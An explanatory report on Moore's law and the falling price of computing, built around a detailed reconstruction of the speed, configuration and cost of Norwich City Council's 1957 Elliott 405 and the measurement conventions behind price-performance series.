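# Moore's law and the falling cost of computing, from the Elliott 405 of 1957 to AI chips

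## What Moore's law says and how it differs from the price of computing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economically made computer chip doubles at a regular interval. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California and later co-founded Intel. He first gave the interval as one year, then revised it to two. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many electronic parts and the wiring between them. Most of the parts are transistors, which act as switches, but Moore also counted resistors, diodes and capacitors.

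Computing has meanwhile become cheaper by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a fall that writers often confuse with Moore's law. The Elliott 405 computer shown in a well-known 1957 photograph, on its way to Norwich City Council, had no chip components to count. Tom Halfhill, in Microprocessor Report (2004), dates the first commercial integrated circuits of the modern, planar type to 1961. Comparing the Elliott 405 with a modern machine therefore measures the price of computing, which is a different quantity with a longer history.

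### Moore's statements of 1965 and 1975

Moore's original argument was about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But past a certain size, defects ruin so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. Each component therefore costs least at some number in between. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 for the technology of the day. He observed that it had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason why this pace should not continue for at least ten more years, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

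Moore's projection of about 65,000 components by 1975 fits a line that starts with a single transistor in 1959 and doubles every year, since sixteen doublings of one make 65,536. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that the line began there. Halfhill criticized the projection because fifty components in 1965, doubled ten times, make only 51,200.

Two other forecasts in the 1965 article matter more to a reader interested in prices. Moore expected that by 1970 the cost per component would be lowest on chips with about 1,000 components, twenty times as many as in 1965, and would be a tenth of what it was in 1965. A twentyfold rise in five years means the component count doubles about every 14 months, while a tenfold fall means the cost per component halves every year and a half. So even in 1965, Moore expected the component count to rise faster than the cost per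 component fell.

Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that the component count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, for a combined factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly reducing wasted space between components. The densest memory chips of 1975 had almost no such space left, and he expected at most another factor of four from such improvements. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

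The slowdown came immediately. Moore had forecast a later one because he knew Intel was preparing bigger memory chips, but Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their contents, so they never reached the market. In a public conversation transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), he put the actual record at nine doublings in the first ten years and one about every 21 months after that. His 1975 figures imply a similar rate, since they attribute a factor of 640 in sixteen years to chip size and fine lines alone, which is a doubling every 20.6 months.

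Many people nevertheless quote the law with a period of 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel, explained at the 2005 event where the number came from. Doubling the transistors every two years allowed microprocessor performance to double about every 18 months, and Intel promoted the performance figure because it helped to sell processors. Listeners then applied the 18 months to transistors. House's account is more reliable than Halfhill's guess a year earlier that people split the difference between 12 and 24 months, because House was describing his own company's marketing. The 18-month period therefore describes performance, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives the same period, 1.5 years, for the doubling of personal computers' computing capacity between 1975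 and 2009.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, whose long price series is a standard source on the subject, makes this mistake in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which is otherwise careful with rates. The paper attributes the 18-month forecast to Moore's 1975 revision. Over decades, the choice of doubling period makes an enormous difference. Halfhill projected each version of the law from 50 components in 1965 to 2004. The one-year version gave 27.4 trillion transistors, the 18-month version 3.3 billion and the two-year version 37 million. Intel's Pentium M had 170 million in 2004, so the two-year version was too low by a factor of nearly five and the 18-month version too high by a factor of about 19.

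### Four quantities that move separately

For long periods, chips gained components, machines got faster, and the price per component and per unit of computing fell, because for decades smaller components were both cheaper and faster. Moore's law describes only the number of components per chip. Intel's *Press Kit* does include cost, describing a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", but that condition applies to the cost of the chip and doesn't specify what the chip can do.

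Speed is the amount of calculation a machine does per second, and engineers must design chips to turn extra components into speed. Around 2005 heat stopped them from raising clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, although chips went on gaining transistors. Using standard performance tests, the Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) that the time needed for a single task improved more slowly from then on, while the number of tasks a processor could finish at the same time kept growing at about the old pace until 2015. Speed can also grow faster than the component count. A buyer can connect more chips, as IBM did with the 131,072 processors of its Blue Gene/L supercomputer, or a designer can let the chip work with shorter numbers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware,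 the speed of machine-learning chips on 16-bit numbers has risen by 36 percent a year, and special number formats and circuits have added further gains.

The price per component depends on the market as well as on manufacturing costs. In the 1997 interview, Moore said that prices of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had dropped 80 percent within a year. He attributed the drop to the balance of demand and capacity. A memory maker with an expensive plant and too few orders keeps the plant running and cuts its prices. Doubling every two years yields a factor of only 1.4 in one year, so Moore's law doesn't explain most of that fivefold fall.

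The price a buyer pays for a unit of computing is different again, partly because a computer contains much besides its processor. Nordhaus priced a Dell desktop of late 2005 at $809 and its processor at $218. If every component on the processor had cost half as much, halving the processor's price, the computer would have been only 13 percent cheaper. Faster machines do not always provide cheaper computing. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. The price of computing can also fall while the hardware stays the same. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

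### Units, constant prices and logarithmic charts

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers that the machine stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP counts measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine does it, in operations per second. The rate is commonly written "FLOPS", which makes the two easy to confuse. A machine that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

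Price-performance is computing speed per unit of money. A chip that costs $1,000 and reaches 10¹² FLOP/s offers 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. Comparisons must use the same number format, since many newer chips are faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once; developers now use GPUs to train AI systems.) The cost of computation is the money needed for a fixed amount of calculation, so it depends on how many hours the machine works over its life. It also includes running costs where data exist.

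Both measures need constant prices, which are adjusted for general inflation so that a dollar buys about as much in one year as in another. The adjustment is small over a few years but large over decades. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent a year in the dollars buyers paid. At 3 percent inflation, general prices rise nearly sixfold in sixty years.

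Analysts usually plot these series on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Growth at a steady percentage rate, which curves upward on an ordinary axis, becomes a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. Moore used an axis on which each step was one doubling, and he admitted in 2006 that this made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

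A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. The number of components in 1975 was one doubling short of the 1965 prediction, or half what was expected, but on a chart sixteen doublings high the gap is only one sixteenth of the height. A straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence of what is growing. By 1995 Moore was remarking that people used the name "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

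### Doubling times and the three kinds of percent

Suppose that a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year. After *T* years it has grown by *g*ᵀ, and it has doubled when *g*ᵀ = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For the 49 percent growth that Epoch AI found, *g* is 1.49, ln *g* is 0.399 and the doubling time is 1.7 years. A doubling time of *T* years gives *g* = 2^(1/*T*). With only two observations *n* years apart, *g* is the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, raised to the power 1/*n*. If price-performance doubles in *T* years, the price of a given speed halves in the same time.

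Authors mean different things by a percentage. An ordinary rate of *p* percent a year means *g* = 1 + *p*/100. Nordhaus reports natural-logarithm rates, for which *g* = e^(*p*/100), because ordinary percentages are awkward for very high growth rates. In ordinary percentages, a doubling is +100 percent and the halving that undoes it is −50 percent, whereas in natural logarithms they are +69.3 and −69.3. Coyle and Hampton use base-ten logarithms, for which *g* = 10^(*p*/100). Epoch AI sometimes also uses base-ten logarithms, but expresses them as orders of magnitude per year. For example, Epoch AI (2026) lists the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar as 1.49 times a year, a doubling in 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

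| What is growing | Factor per year | Ordinary percent | Natural-log percent | Base-10 log percent | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, 1980s to 1990s | 2.10 | 110 | 74.2 | 32.2 | 0.93 |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 rate | 2.00 | 100 | 69.3 | 30.1 | 1.0 |
| The "18 months" version | 1.59 | 59 | 46.2 | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 49 | 39.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
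| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 rate | 1.41 | 41 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| GPU performance per dollar, 2015 to 2022 | 1.21 | 21 | 18.7 | 8.1 | 3.7 |

The top and bottom rows come from Nordhaus and from Coyle and Hampton. Nordhaus gives 74.2 percent as the yearly fall in the cost of computation between the 1980s and the 1990s. That corresponds to a factor of 2.10 a year, which is a yearly price fall of 52 percent rather than 74. Coyle and Hampton give 8.1 percent for GPUs, a factor of 1.21. Progress became about four times slower, based on the doubling times of 0.93 and 3.7 years. Comparing the two published percentages directly would wrongly suggest that it became nine times slower.

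Published rates may not be labelled with the convention used. Coyle and Hampton state the base for their results on ordinary processors but not for those on GPUs, where they write of a decline of around 8 percent per year. Their GPU rates, 14.2 before 2015 and 8.1 afterwards, give doubling times of 2.1 and 3.7 years if read in base ten, but 5.2 and 8.9 years if read as ordinary percentages. Their GPU data came from Epoch AI, and only the base-ten reading is compatible with an earlier Epoch AI study, which found doubling times of 2.07 years for the GPUs typical of machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time.

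The 18-month error can substantially change comparisons with Moore's law. Nordhaus reported that computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. If he measured from the 18-month version, which is 46 percent a year in natural logs, computer power grew 64 percent a year on that scale. It would then have grown about 29 percent a year faster than the two-year law that Moore actually stated.

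This report estimates how far the price of computing has fallen. It first establishes the facts about one machine, the Elliott 405, and what to count. It then compares the 405 with a modern computer and fits a trend to hundreds of machines, treating memory separately. The later sections cover the causes of the fall, the price of AI computing in late 2026, and the forecasts that people build on such trends.

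## Establishing the facts about one machine: the Elliott 405 at Norwich

The Elliott 405 was a business computer that Elliott Brothers, a London engineering company, first delivered in 1956. Norwich City Council bought one of the earliest, and a photograph of its arrival has circulated online for years to illustrate progress in computing. Open Culture (2014) reprinted the photograph with the archive's description, and Spinellis (2015) listed the machine's specifications beside those of a Raspberry Pi, a very small modern computer. A price comparison that starts from this photograph depends on the machine's cost, speed and storage capacity, and online accounts contain mistakes about all three.

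### The purchase

The Norfolk Record Office, the county's archive, traces the purchase to A. J. Barnard, who became Norwich's City Treasurer in 1953. Within about a year he and his staff began looking for an electronic system to handle the payroll and the rates, a local tax on property. They started talks with Elliott Brothers in 1955, and the council placed its order in January 1956. The Centre for Computing History's *63107 Elliott 405 Computer* catalogues Elliott's description of the machine for possible buyers, dated December 1955, the month before the order. The computer reached the Treasurer's Department in February 1957. The council demonstrated it to the Lord Mayor and the press on 3 April, and it went into service that month.

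When the council placed its order, Elliott had not yet delivered any 405s. *Delivery lists and applications of Elliott 400 Series computers* (2022), from Our Computer Heritage, a website on early British computers, dates the first delivery to July 1956, when Elliott supplied its own computing bureau. The second machine went to National Cash Register, which sold the 405 for Elliott, and the third went to Norwich. The Record Office writes that Norwich ordered "the first Elliott 405", and it may have been the first to order one, though it did not receive the first machine. Elliott seems to have built 33 altogether.

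At first the 405 handled final reminders for the rates, payment of accounts, analysis of spending, water rates, costing and loans. Wages and salaries came later, although payroll was one of the two jobs Barnard had wanted a machine for. Dina Vaughan wrote the first programs for Norwich, according to a photograph caption that a reader quoted below the Record Office's account. The computer historian Lavington (2025) also credits her with a major role in the 405's software in *Tales from the life of a formidable lady*. Vaughan left Elliott in 1958 and founded Britain's first independent software house the next year.

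The machine in the photograph served Norwich for about four and a half years. Our Computer Heritage records that the council replaced it with a larger 405 in October 1961. Hansard's *Local authorities computers*, a parliamentary list that includes machines from as late as February 1965, gives the same month for Norwich's 405. Another reader, commenting below the Record Office's account, claims that the original ran without stopping for about ten years. Perhaps the reader was thinking of both machines. The difference matters because the cost of computation depends on how long a machine works.

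### How the machine worked

The 405 calculated with valves, glass vacuum tubes that served as switches before transistors replaced them. It stored numbers and instructions in words of 32 binary digits, or bits, and worked through each word one bit at a time. This saved equipment, because a single adding circuit could handle all 32 bits in turn, but made the machine slow. According to Our Computer Heritage's *Systems architectures for the Elliott 400 Series computers* (2022), each bit took 3 microseconds, and a gap of two bits separated successive words. A word therefore took 34 × 3 = 102 microseconds, or 0.102 milliseconds (ms), to pass through the machine. Elliott's programmers called this interval a word time and used it as their unit of speed.

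An instruction took up half a word. In arithmetic instructions, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Instruction sets and instruction times for the Elliott 400 Series computers* (2022), four bits specified the operation, nine gave the address of the number to use, two could select a register for changing that address, and the last marked the type of instruction. Nine bits can distinguish 512 addresses, which was also the maximum number of words in the standard machine's fast memory. One of the sixteen operations multiplied by small constants, including 10 and 12, to speed up conversions in decimal and in sterling. A council's accounts often needed such conversions because a shilling was worth twelve pence.

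The fast memory consisted of nickel delay lines. A coil at one end of a nickel wire turned each electrical pulse into a sound wave, which travelled along the wire. A coil at the other end turned it back into a pulse, and amplifiers sent it round again, because data that stopped circulating were lost. Museums Victoria has one of these units from a 405 that worked in Sydney. It is 37 centimetres square and 5.5 centimetres thick, with four valves and eight fine wires strung around a disc, and it held 16 words, or 64 bytes. A 405 had between 20 and 32 such lines, which together held 320 to 512 words (1,280 to 2,048 bytes). A few shorter lines held one word each, so the machine could read that word without waiting for others to pass.

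Programs and data that did not fit in fast memory went on a magnetic drum that held 4,096 words, or 16 kilobytes. The drum turned once in about 13 ms, and the machine copied data between the drum and fast memory in blocks of 64 words. Customers who needed more storage could choose a magnetic disc of 16,384 or about 32,000 words instead.

Files too large for the drum were stored on 35 mm film with a magnetic coating. Elliott's laboratory at Borehamwood was close to the Elstree film studios, which already used such film to record sound. A 1,000-foot reel held about 1.2 million characters, and the machine normally read 300 characters a second, so reading a full reel took over an hour. For a business customer, reading speed could matter more than arithmetic speed. While one character was being read from film, the processor could do at most about eleven simple additions, if each took the minimum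 instruction time of 0.306 ms.

### Why its speed is a range

That minimum covers three steps of one word time each: fetching an instruction, reading or writing a number in memory, and performing the operation. Multiplication took 33 word times, which Our Computer Heritage rounds to 3.3 ms, so the machine could multiply about 300 times a second at best. These were fixed-point operations, in which the position of the point stays the same. The 405 had no floating-point instructions, so it has no FLOP/s figure in the strict sense.

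Additions often took much longer than the minimum, because a word in a 16-word delay line is available only once every 16 word times, when it emerges from the wire. The designers spaced consecutive addresses three word times apart, so after reading a pair of instructions from one address, the machine had two word times to collect two numbers before the next pair emerged. If both numbers emerged in that gap, the machine did not have to wait for them.

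Our Computer Heritage gives an example of what happened otherwise. Two additions are stored together at address 4, and the numbers they need are at addresses 20 and 5. Consecutive addresses are three word times apart in a cycle of 16, so addresses 4 and 20 emerge at the same moment. When the machine has read the instructions, it has just missed the first number and must wait a whole cycle of 16 word times. Address 5 emerges 3 word times later and supplies the second number. The next pair of instructions is also at address 5, so the machine must wait another 16. The total is 35 word times, compared with 3 in the best case.

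Our Computer Heritage converts these totals to 10.71 and 0.918 ms, figures that other accounts have copied. Both are three times too large because they come from multiplying the totals by the minimum instruction time, 0.306 ms, instead of the word time, 0.102 ms. Other figures on the website confirm this word time. A delay line of 16 words takes 1.6 ms to circulate, and a multiplication of 33 word times takes 3.3 ms. The pair of additions therefore took 3.57 ms in the slow case and 0.306 ms in the fast one.

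The fast-case figure of 0.306 ms for two additions is also the minimum that Our Computer Heritage gives for a single instruction. Both figures can be right only if the machine overlapped the steps of the two additions. If it did, it could do about 6,500 additions a second. Otherwise the limit was about 3,300, which is the safer number to use. In the slow case it did about 560. The 405's speed at addition varied by a factor of about six, or more if the steps overlapped, depending on where the programmer had put the numbers.

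Pentecost (2018), in *My Working Life*, recalls writing programs for the 405 at Elliott from 1960 to 1962. Some jobs ran for many hours, and a hardware failure could stop them before they finished, so a faster program was more likely to finish. Pentecost wrote a routine that timed other programs, and used it to show that Quicksort, a new sorting method by Tony Hoare, a colleague at Elliott, was faster on the 405 than the company's existing program.

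The routine's specification survives in *Software and Sample Programs for Elliott 401, 402, 403, 405 Computers* (Pentecost, 2024). The 405 had no clock a program could read, so the routine used an output operation as a timer. It started an output that would last a known number of word times, let the program run, then counted how much of the output was left. For a whole job, this measurement is more informative than any instruction time because it includes the waits the program causes.

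### What Norwich bought and what it cost

Elliott sold the 405 as a set of cabinets that customers could combine to suit their work and budget. Each cabinet was about 6 feet 6 inches high on a base 2 feet square and weighed about 320 pounds (145 kg). Our Computer Heritage describes Norwich's first machine as a small system with about nine cabinets and a control console. A medium system had at least 15 cabinets, and the largest possible would have had 82.

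Our Computer Heritage does not list Norwich's cabinets, but it does give the number of cabinets and the amount of fast memory for each type of unit. One combination fits well:

| Unit | Cabinets | Fast memory (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2 | 128 |
| Magnetic drum | 2 | 128 |
| Film store with two decks | 3 | 64 |
| Simple input and output | 1 | none listed |
| Power supply | 1 | none listed |
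| Total | 9 | 320 |

The total of 320 words is exactly the minimum of twenty delay lines, so this is a plausible basic 405. The configuration also suits a treasurer's department with files to keep. It is still an inference, because other combinations also come to nine cabinets. For example, a system with a disc instead of the drum could have omitted the film store.

The price of a 405 depended on its configuration. In 1957 it ranged from £50,000 to £125,000 and averaged about £85,000, according to Our Computer Heritage, which takes the figures from Simon Lavington's history of the company, *Moving Targets* (2011). The average can't be taken as the price of Norwich's machine. If price rose with the number of cabinets, a small system should have cost less than the average, perhaps not much more than £50,000. Using £85,000 for a machine that cost £50,000 would overstate its price by 70 percent.

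Neither Our Computer Heritage nor the Record Office gives the price Norwich paid. Good places to start looking are Lavington's book and Barnard's article, "The First Year with a Business Computer", published in The Computer Journal in April 1958. Barnard had presented the material to the British Computer Society the previous November, after seven months of operation. The council's own accounts, if they survive, would be better evidence.

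Prices of other machines are only a rough check on what Norwich paid. An Elliott 402, the company's smaller scientific computer, cost about £27,000 in 1955. Commercial Motor's *More Details About Manchester Computer* puts the initial cost of a machine for Manchester's City Treasurer at £45,000 in 1960. Norwich could plausibly have paid close to the bottom of the 405's price range, but the Manchester price can't establish that because the machine came from another maker three years later.

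OneSwitch's *Reaction Tester*, an account of a 405 that a Berkshire school received second-hand in the 1960s, puts the model's cost at around £200,000 in 1957, 60 percent above the top of Lavington's range. The account does not explain the difference. Lavington's range is the better choice because it comes from a detailed history of the manufacturer and allows for different configurations.

### Checking the figures that circulate online

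Spinellis's table gives the 405's "instruction cycle time" as 10.71 to 0.918 ms, or 93 to 1,089 instructions a second. These are the times that Our Computer Heritage gives for two additions, so the table understates the machine's speed by half. The mistake is easy to make because Our Computer Heritage lists 10.71 ms as the maximum for a single addition on one page and as the total for two on another. The conversion error described above understates the speed by a further factor of three, so the table's lowest figure, 93 instructions a second, should be about 560.

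The machine's size can be checked by multiplying the number of cabinets by the weight of each. Spinellis lists 21 cabinets, as does a comment below the Record Office's account, and gives a weight of 3 to 6 tons. Twenty-one cabinets at 320 pounds each weigh exactly 3 British tons, while nine weigh about 1.3 tons, not counting the console and other equipment. The "nearly six tons" in OneSwitch's account would require about 41 cabinets. A 405 could have that many, but not the small system that Norwich bought. Spinellis also gives the base of each cabinet as 77 centimetres square instead of about 60. The extra cabinets and wider bases together make the Norwich machine nearly four times too bulky.

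The comment is also right that the photograph shows only part of the computer, which the Record Office replied it had never realised. Readers who mistake that part for the whole machine will underestimate its size, though relying on Spinellis's table leads to an overestimate.

Memory figures go wrong when writers don't specify which memory they mean. Spinellis's 1,280 bytes of fast memory is correct for a machine with the minimum of twenty delay lines. But the table lists the 16-kilobyte drum as "main memory", the same heading it uses for the Raspberry Pi's working memory. The 405 had to copy numbers from the drum into the delay lines before it could do arithmetic on them, so the drum's role was closer to that of a modern computer's disk.

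A 2023 blog post gives the 405 "8k of memory". This matches the number of instructions the drum could hold (4,096 words with two instructions each, or 8,192), though that may be a coincidence. It does not match the size in bytes of either the fast memory or the drum. Specialists also make small mistakes about this machine. A caption in Lavington's slides places it in the Treasurer's Department in 1956, but it was ordered that year and did not arrive until February 1957.

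The errors in price and speed make the 405 look more expensive and slower than it was, so they exaggerate the later fall in the price of computing. Spinellis's figures imply that a buyer paid between £78 and £914 for each addition per second. At the lowest price, £50,000, the corrected speeds give about £15 to £89. If Norwich paid that price, the published table overstates the cost of its computing by a factor of five to ten.

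## Choosing what to count and what it costs

The figures of £15 to £89 above come from dividing the Elliott 405's price by its speed at addition. This calculation requires choosing a unit of output, here an addition, and a measure of cost, here the purchase price alone. Every series on the price of computing depends on both choices, and two respectable series can differ by a factor of more than ten thousand after 35 years.

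### Additions and instructions per second

The oldest measure is the time a machine takes to add two numbers. It suits the mechanical calculators sold before the Second World War, because nearly all of them were built for addition. Nordhaus uses it for machines up to about 1944, provided the numbers have the same length. It suits computers less well. *Performance Measures for Computers*, by Triplett, cites counts in which additions made up only 13 to 25 percent of the instructions that early mainframes (large central computers) carried out, and multiplications 5 or 6 percent. The largest group was logical and miscellaneous instructions, which were hard to time.

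A computer's speed can be measured by counting instructions of every kind, usually in millions per second (MIPS). A processor that runs at 10 million clock ticks a second and needs two ticks per instruction has a speed of 5 MIPS. But some instructions do more than others. The 405 could multiply by 12 in a single instruction. A machine without that instruction might need several to do the same job, and if it finished in the same time, it would have the higher MIPS rating. The textbook *Structure of Computer Systems* therefore limits MIPS to comparisons within one family of machines. Triplett cites an estimate that using MIPS to compare different designs introduces an error of 10 to 30 percent.

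MIPS later acquired another meaning. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the 2007 paper, says that testers ran a short program called Dhrystone and compared the result with that of a VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer that they defined as a 1 MIPS machine. Such a rating is a ratio of speeds and no longer counts instructions. A reader's comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) calls 1 MIPS a gross overestimate for the VAX. If so, mixing the two kinds of rating makes the later machines look too fast.

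### The formulas of Moravec and Knight

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus (2007) prints the formula as:

Computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

The top line represents the information in a typical operation, and the bottom line is the average time per operation if a program does seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus prints no units beside the formula, but they can be worked out from his definition of one unit of power, which is the power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. Five decimal digits are equivalent to 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus lists the memory for manual calculation as 3.32 bits, or one digit. The top line is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and the bottom line is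 (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1. Dividing them gives 0.99, or about one unit, so times must be in seconds, and memory and word length in bits.

The 2007 formula is the one to use, because the 2002 version is different and doesn't work as printed. The 2002 version uses the full word length and multiplies the result by 0.05. Nordhaus gives an example machine that should score 1 million, but the printed formula gives 31.5 million. Dividing by 32, the standard word length in bits, brings the result to 0.99 million, so the printed formula probably omits that division by mistake.

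Moravec's formula needs only four facts about a machine, which historians can find for almost any computer since 1940. It leaves out logical instructions, input and output, and gains from better software. It also gives memory very little weight, because doubling the memory adds only one to the numerator.

Kenneth Knight, who published his index in 1966 while at the RAND Corporation, included more. He timed five kinds of operation and weighted them by how often they occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. Nordhaus (2007) summarizes the result as:

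Computer power = 10⁶ × [(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time]

Counting input and output suits a machine like the 405, with its slow film store. If most of a job's time goes on reading files, a faster processor hardly raises Knight's score, and a city treasurer would likewise have seen little improvement. However, the weights come from IBM machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. Triplett notes that Knight kept the 1963 weights in updates up to 1979, and that some of the values he used to combine memory with speed were arbitrary.

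The printed formula is also unreliable for calculation. Nordhaus put a square root over the whole fraction in 2002 but left it out in 2007. Doubling a machine's memory raises its score by 41 percent with the root and by 100 percent without it. Both versions summarize a more complicated method, so Knight's own articles are a better source for calculating a Knight score.

### Benchmarks and peak FLOP/s

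A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers time on different machines. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known suite for processors. Its 2000 edition included file compression, chess, a car-crash simulation and a problem in quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks. Because a benchmark measures how long whole tasks take, it reflects design improvements that a count of clock ticks would miss.

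The choice of tasks still affects the measured rate of improvement. Nordhaus and a colleague, Eric Weese, compared two suites on the same 30 personal computers from December 1998 to November 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 46 percent a year on one suite and 27 percent on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference. The period was short and the margins of error were wide, but growth rates also differed in a comparison from 1992 to 2002, at 68 percent a year on an office-computer suite and 86 percent on Nordhaus's own index. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. None of these suites weights its tasks by economic importance.

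A benchmark can include only tasks that computers can do when it is designed. Triplett argues that users have gained most from calculations that used to be impossible, such as simulating the airflow over a wing instead of testing the wing in a wind tunnel. Nordhaus concludes that, if anything, the price of computation has fallen faster than his index shows.

To cover more than a century, Nordhaus had to link addition times, Knight's index, MIPS and SPEC scores into one chain, and each link could add error. To check the result, the economist Ray Fair timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Nordhaus reports that Moravec's formula gives 4.7 × 10¹¹ units for those timings, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. But the formula as printed gives only about 1.5 × 10¹¹, assuming 32-bit words and a memory of 256 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. The chained index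 would then be off by a factor of nearly three. That error is modest over eleven orders of magnitude but serious when comparing two machines a few years apart.

Peak FLOP/s, the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy, is the easiest measure to obtain for a modern chip. It is an upper limit, and real programs fall short of it because the units have to wait for data. A benchmark measures the speed that particular programs reached. Not all operations are equal, either. *Structure of Computer Systems* counts a division or square root as four operations and a sine as eight.

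### What an hour of computing costs

Analysts usually start with the purchase price, which they must spread over the machine's working life. For rented machines, the monthly rent already does this, although it may also include maintenance and the owner's profit.

For machines that customers bought, economists calculate the rent that an owner in effect pays to themselves. This is the user cost of capital. With price *P*, interest rate *r*, yearly depreciation *δ* and *H* working hours a year:

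Cost per hour = *P* × (*r* + *δ*) / *H*

Nordhaus ignores taxes and assumes 10 percent interest after inflation, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours a year, or forty hours a week for fifty weeks. He argues that errors of 10 or 20 percent for particular technologies hardly matter when performance improves so fast.

The error in depreciation may be much larger than that. Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* treats the rate at which computer prices fall as a key part of the cost of owning a computer. If a new machine will offer the same computing for half the money next year, this year's machine will lose far more than 10 percent of its value. With depreciation of 50 percent, the yearly cost is 60 percent of the price instead of 20 percent. A constant 10 percent therefore understates the cost of recent computing by up to a factor of three. Nordhaus used 20 percent in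 the 2002 version.

The cost of a computer includes staff, electricity and repairs as well as the purchase price. Nordhaus adds estimates of operating costs, which he found to be a substantial share of the total for many computers. His series leaves out both the cost of software and the performance gains from it. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that measures of processor speed ignore storage and input-output equipment, which account for most of the cost of some systems. The processor fills only two of the nine cabinets in the 405 reconstructed above, so dividing the whole price by the number of additions counts the film store and the drum as part of the cost of adding.

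To get constant prices, an analyst must also choose a deflator, the index to divide by. Dividing by general prices shows how much other consumption a buyer gives up for a calculation. Dividing by wages shows how many hours someone must work to buy it, which is the relevant comparison when a computer replaces clerks. Nordhaus reports both but sees a technical advantage in using wages, because a general price index already includes the falling prices of computers. The choice changes his result for 1850 to 2006 by a factor of ten, since wages rose much faster than prices.

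### A worked example: the Elliott 405

Interest and depreciation together come to 20 percent of the average price of £85,000, or £17,000 a year. Over 2,000 hours that is £8.50 an hour, or £0.00236 a second. The 405 did at least 3,268 additions a second when the programmer had placed the numbers well, so a million additions cost £0.72. With badly placed numbers it did about 560 a second, so a million cost £4.21. The slow speed of 187 additions a second, which would give £12.60, contains the threefold conversion error described earlier.

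The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per hour | Per million additions, well placed | Per million additions, badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's 2007 rates, price £85,000 | £8.50 | £0.72 | £4.21 |
| Price £50,000 | £5.00 | £0.42 | £2.48 |
| Depreciation 20 percent | £12.75 | £1.08 | £6.32 |
| 1,000 working hours a year | £17.00 | £1.45 | £8.43 |

Norwich probably paid closer to £50,000, but it also replaced its machine after about four and a half years. If the machine was worth nothing by then, a buyer who paid £85,000 and required 10 percent interest would have had to recover about £24,400 a year, or £12.20 an hour. This is close to the figure for 20 percent depreciation. The row with 1,000 hours allows for breakdowns. According to a comment on the 2023 article in The Shape of Code, valve computers such as ENIAC spent only 50 to 60 percent of the day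 calculating. ENIAC was a decade older than the 405, so assuming that Norwich's machine worked only half the time is pessimistic.

The table excludes staff and electricity. Every £1,000 a year spent on them adds £0.50 an hour, so a payroll of £17,000 a year would have doubled the cost in the first row. But no single cost assumption in the table changes the answer as much as the placement of numbers in memory, which changes it nearly sixfold.

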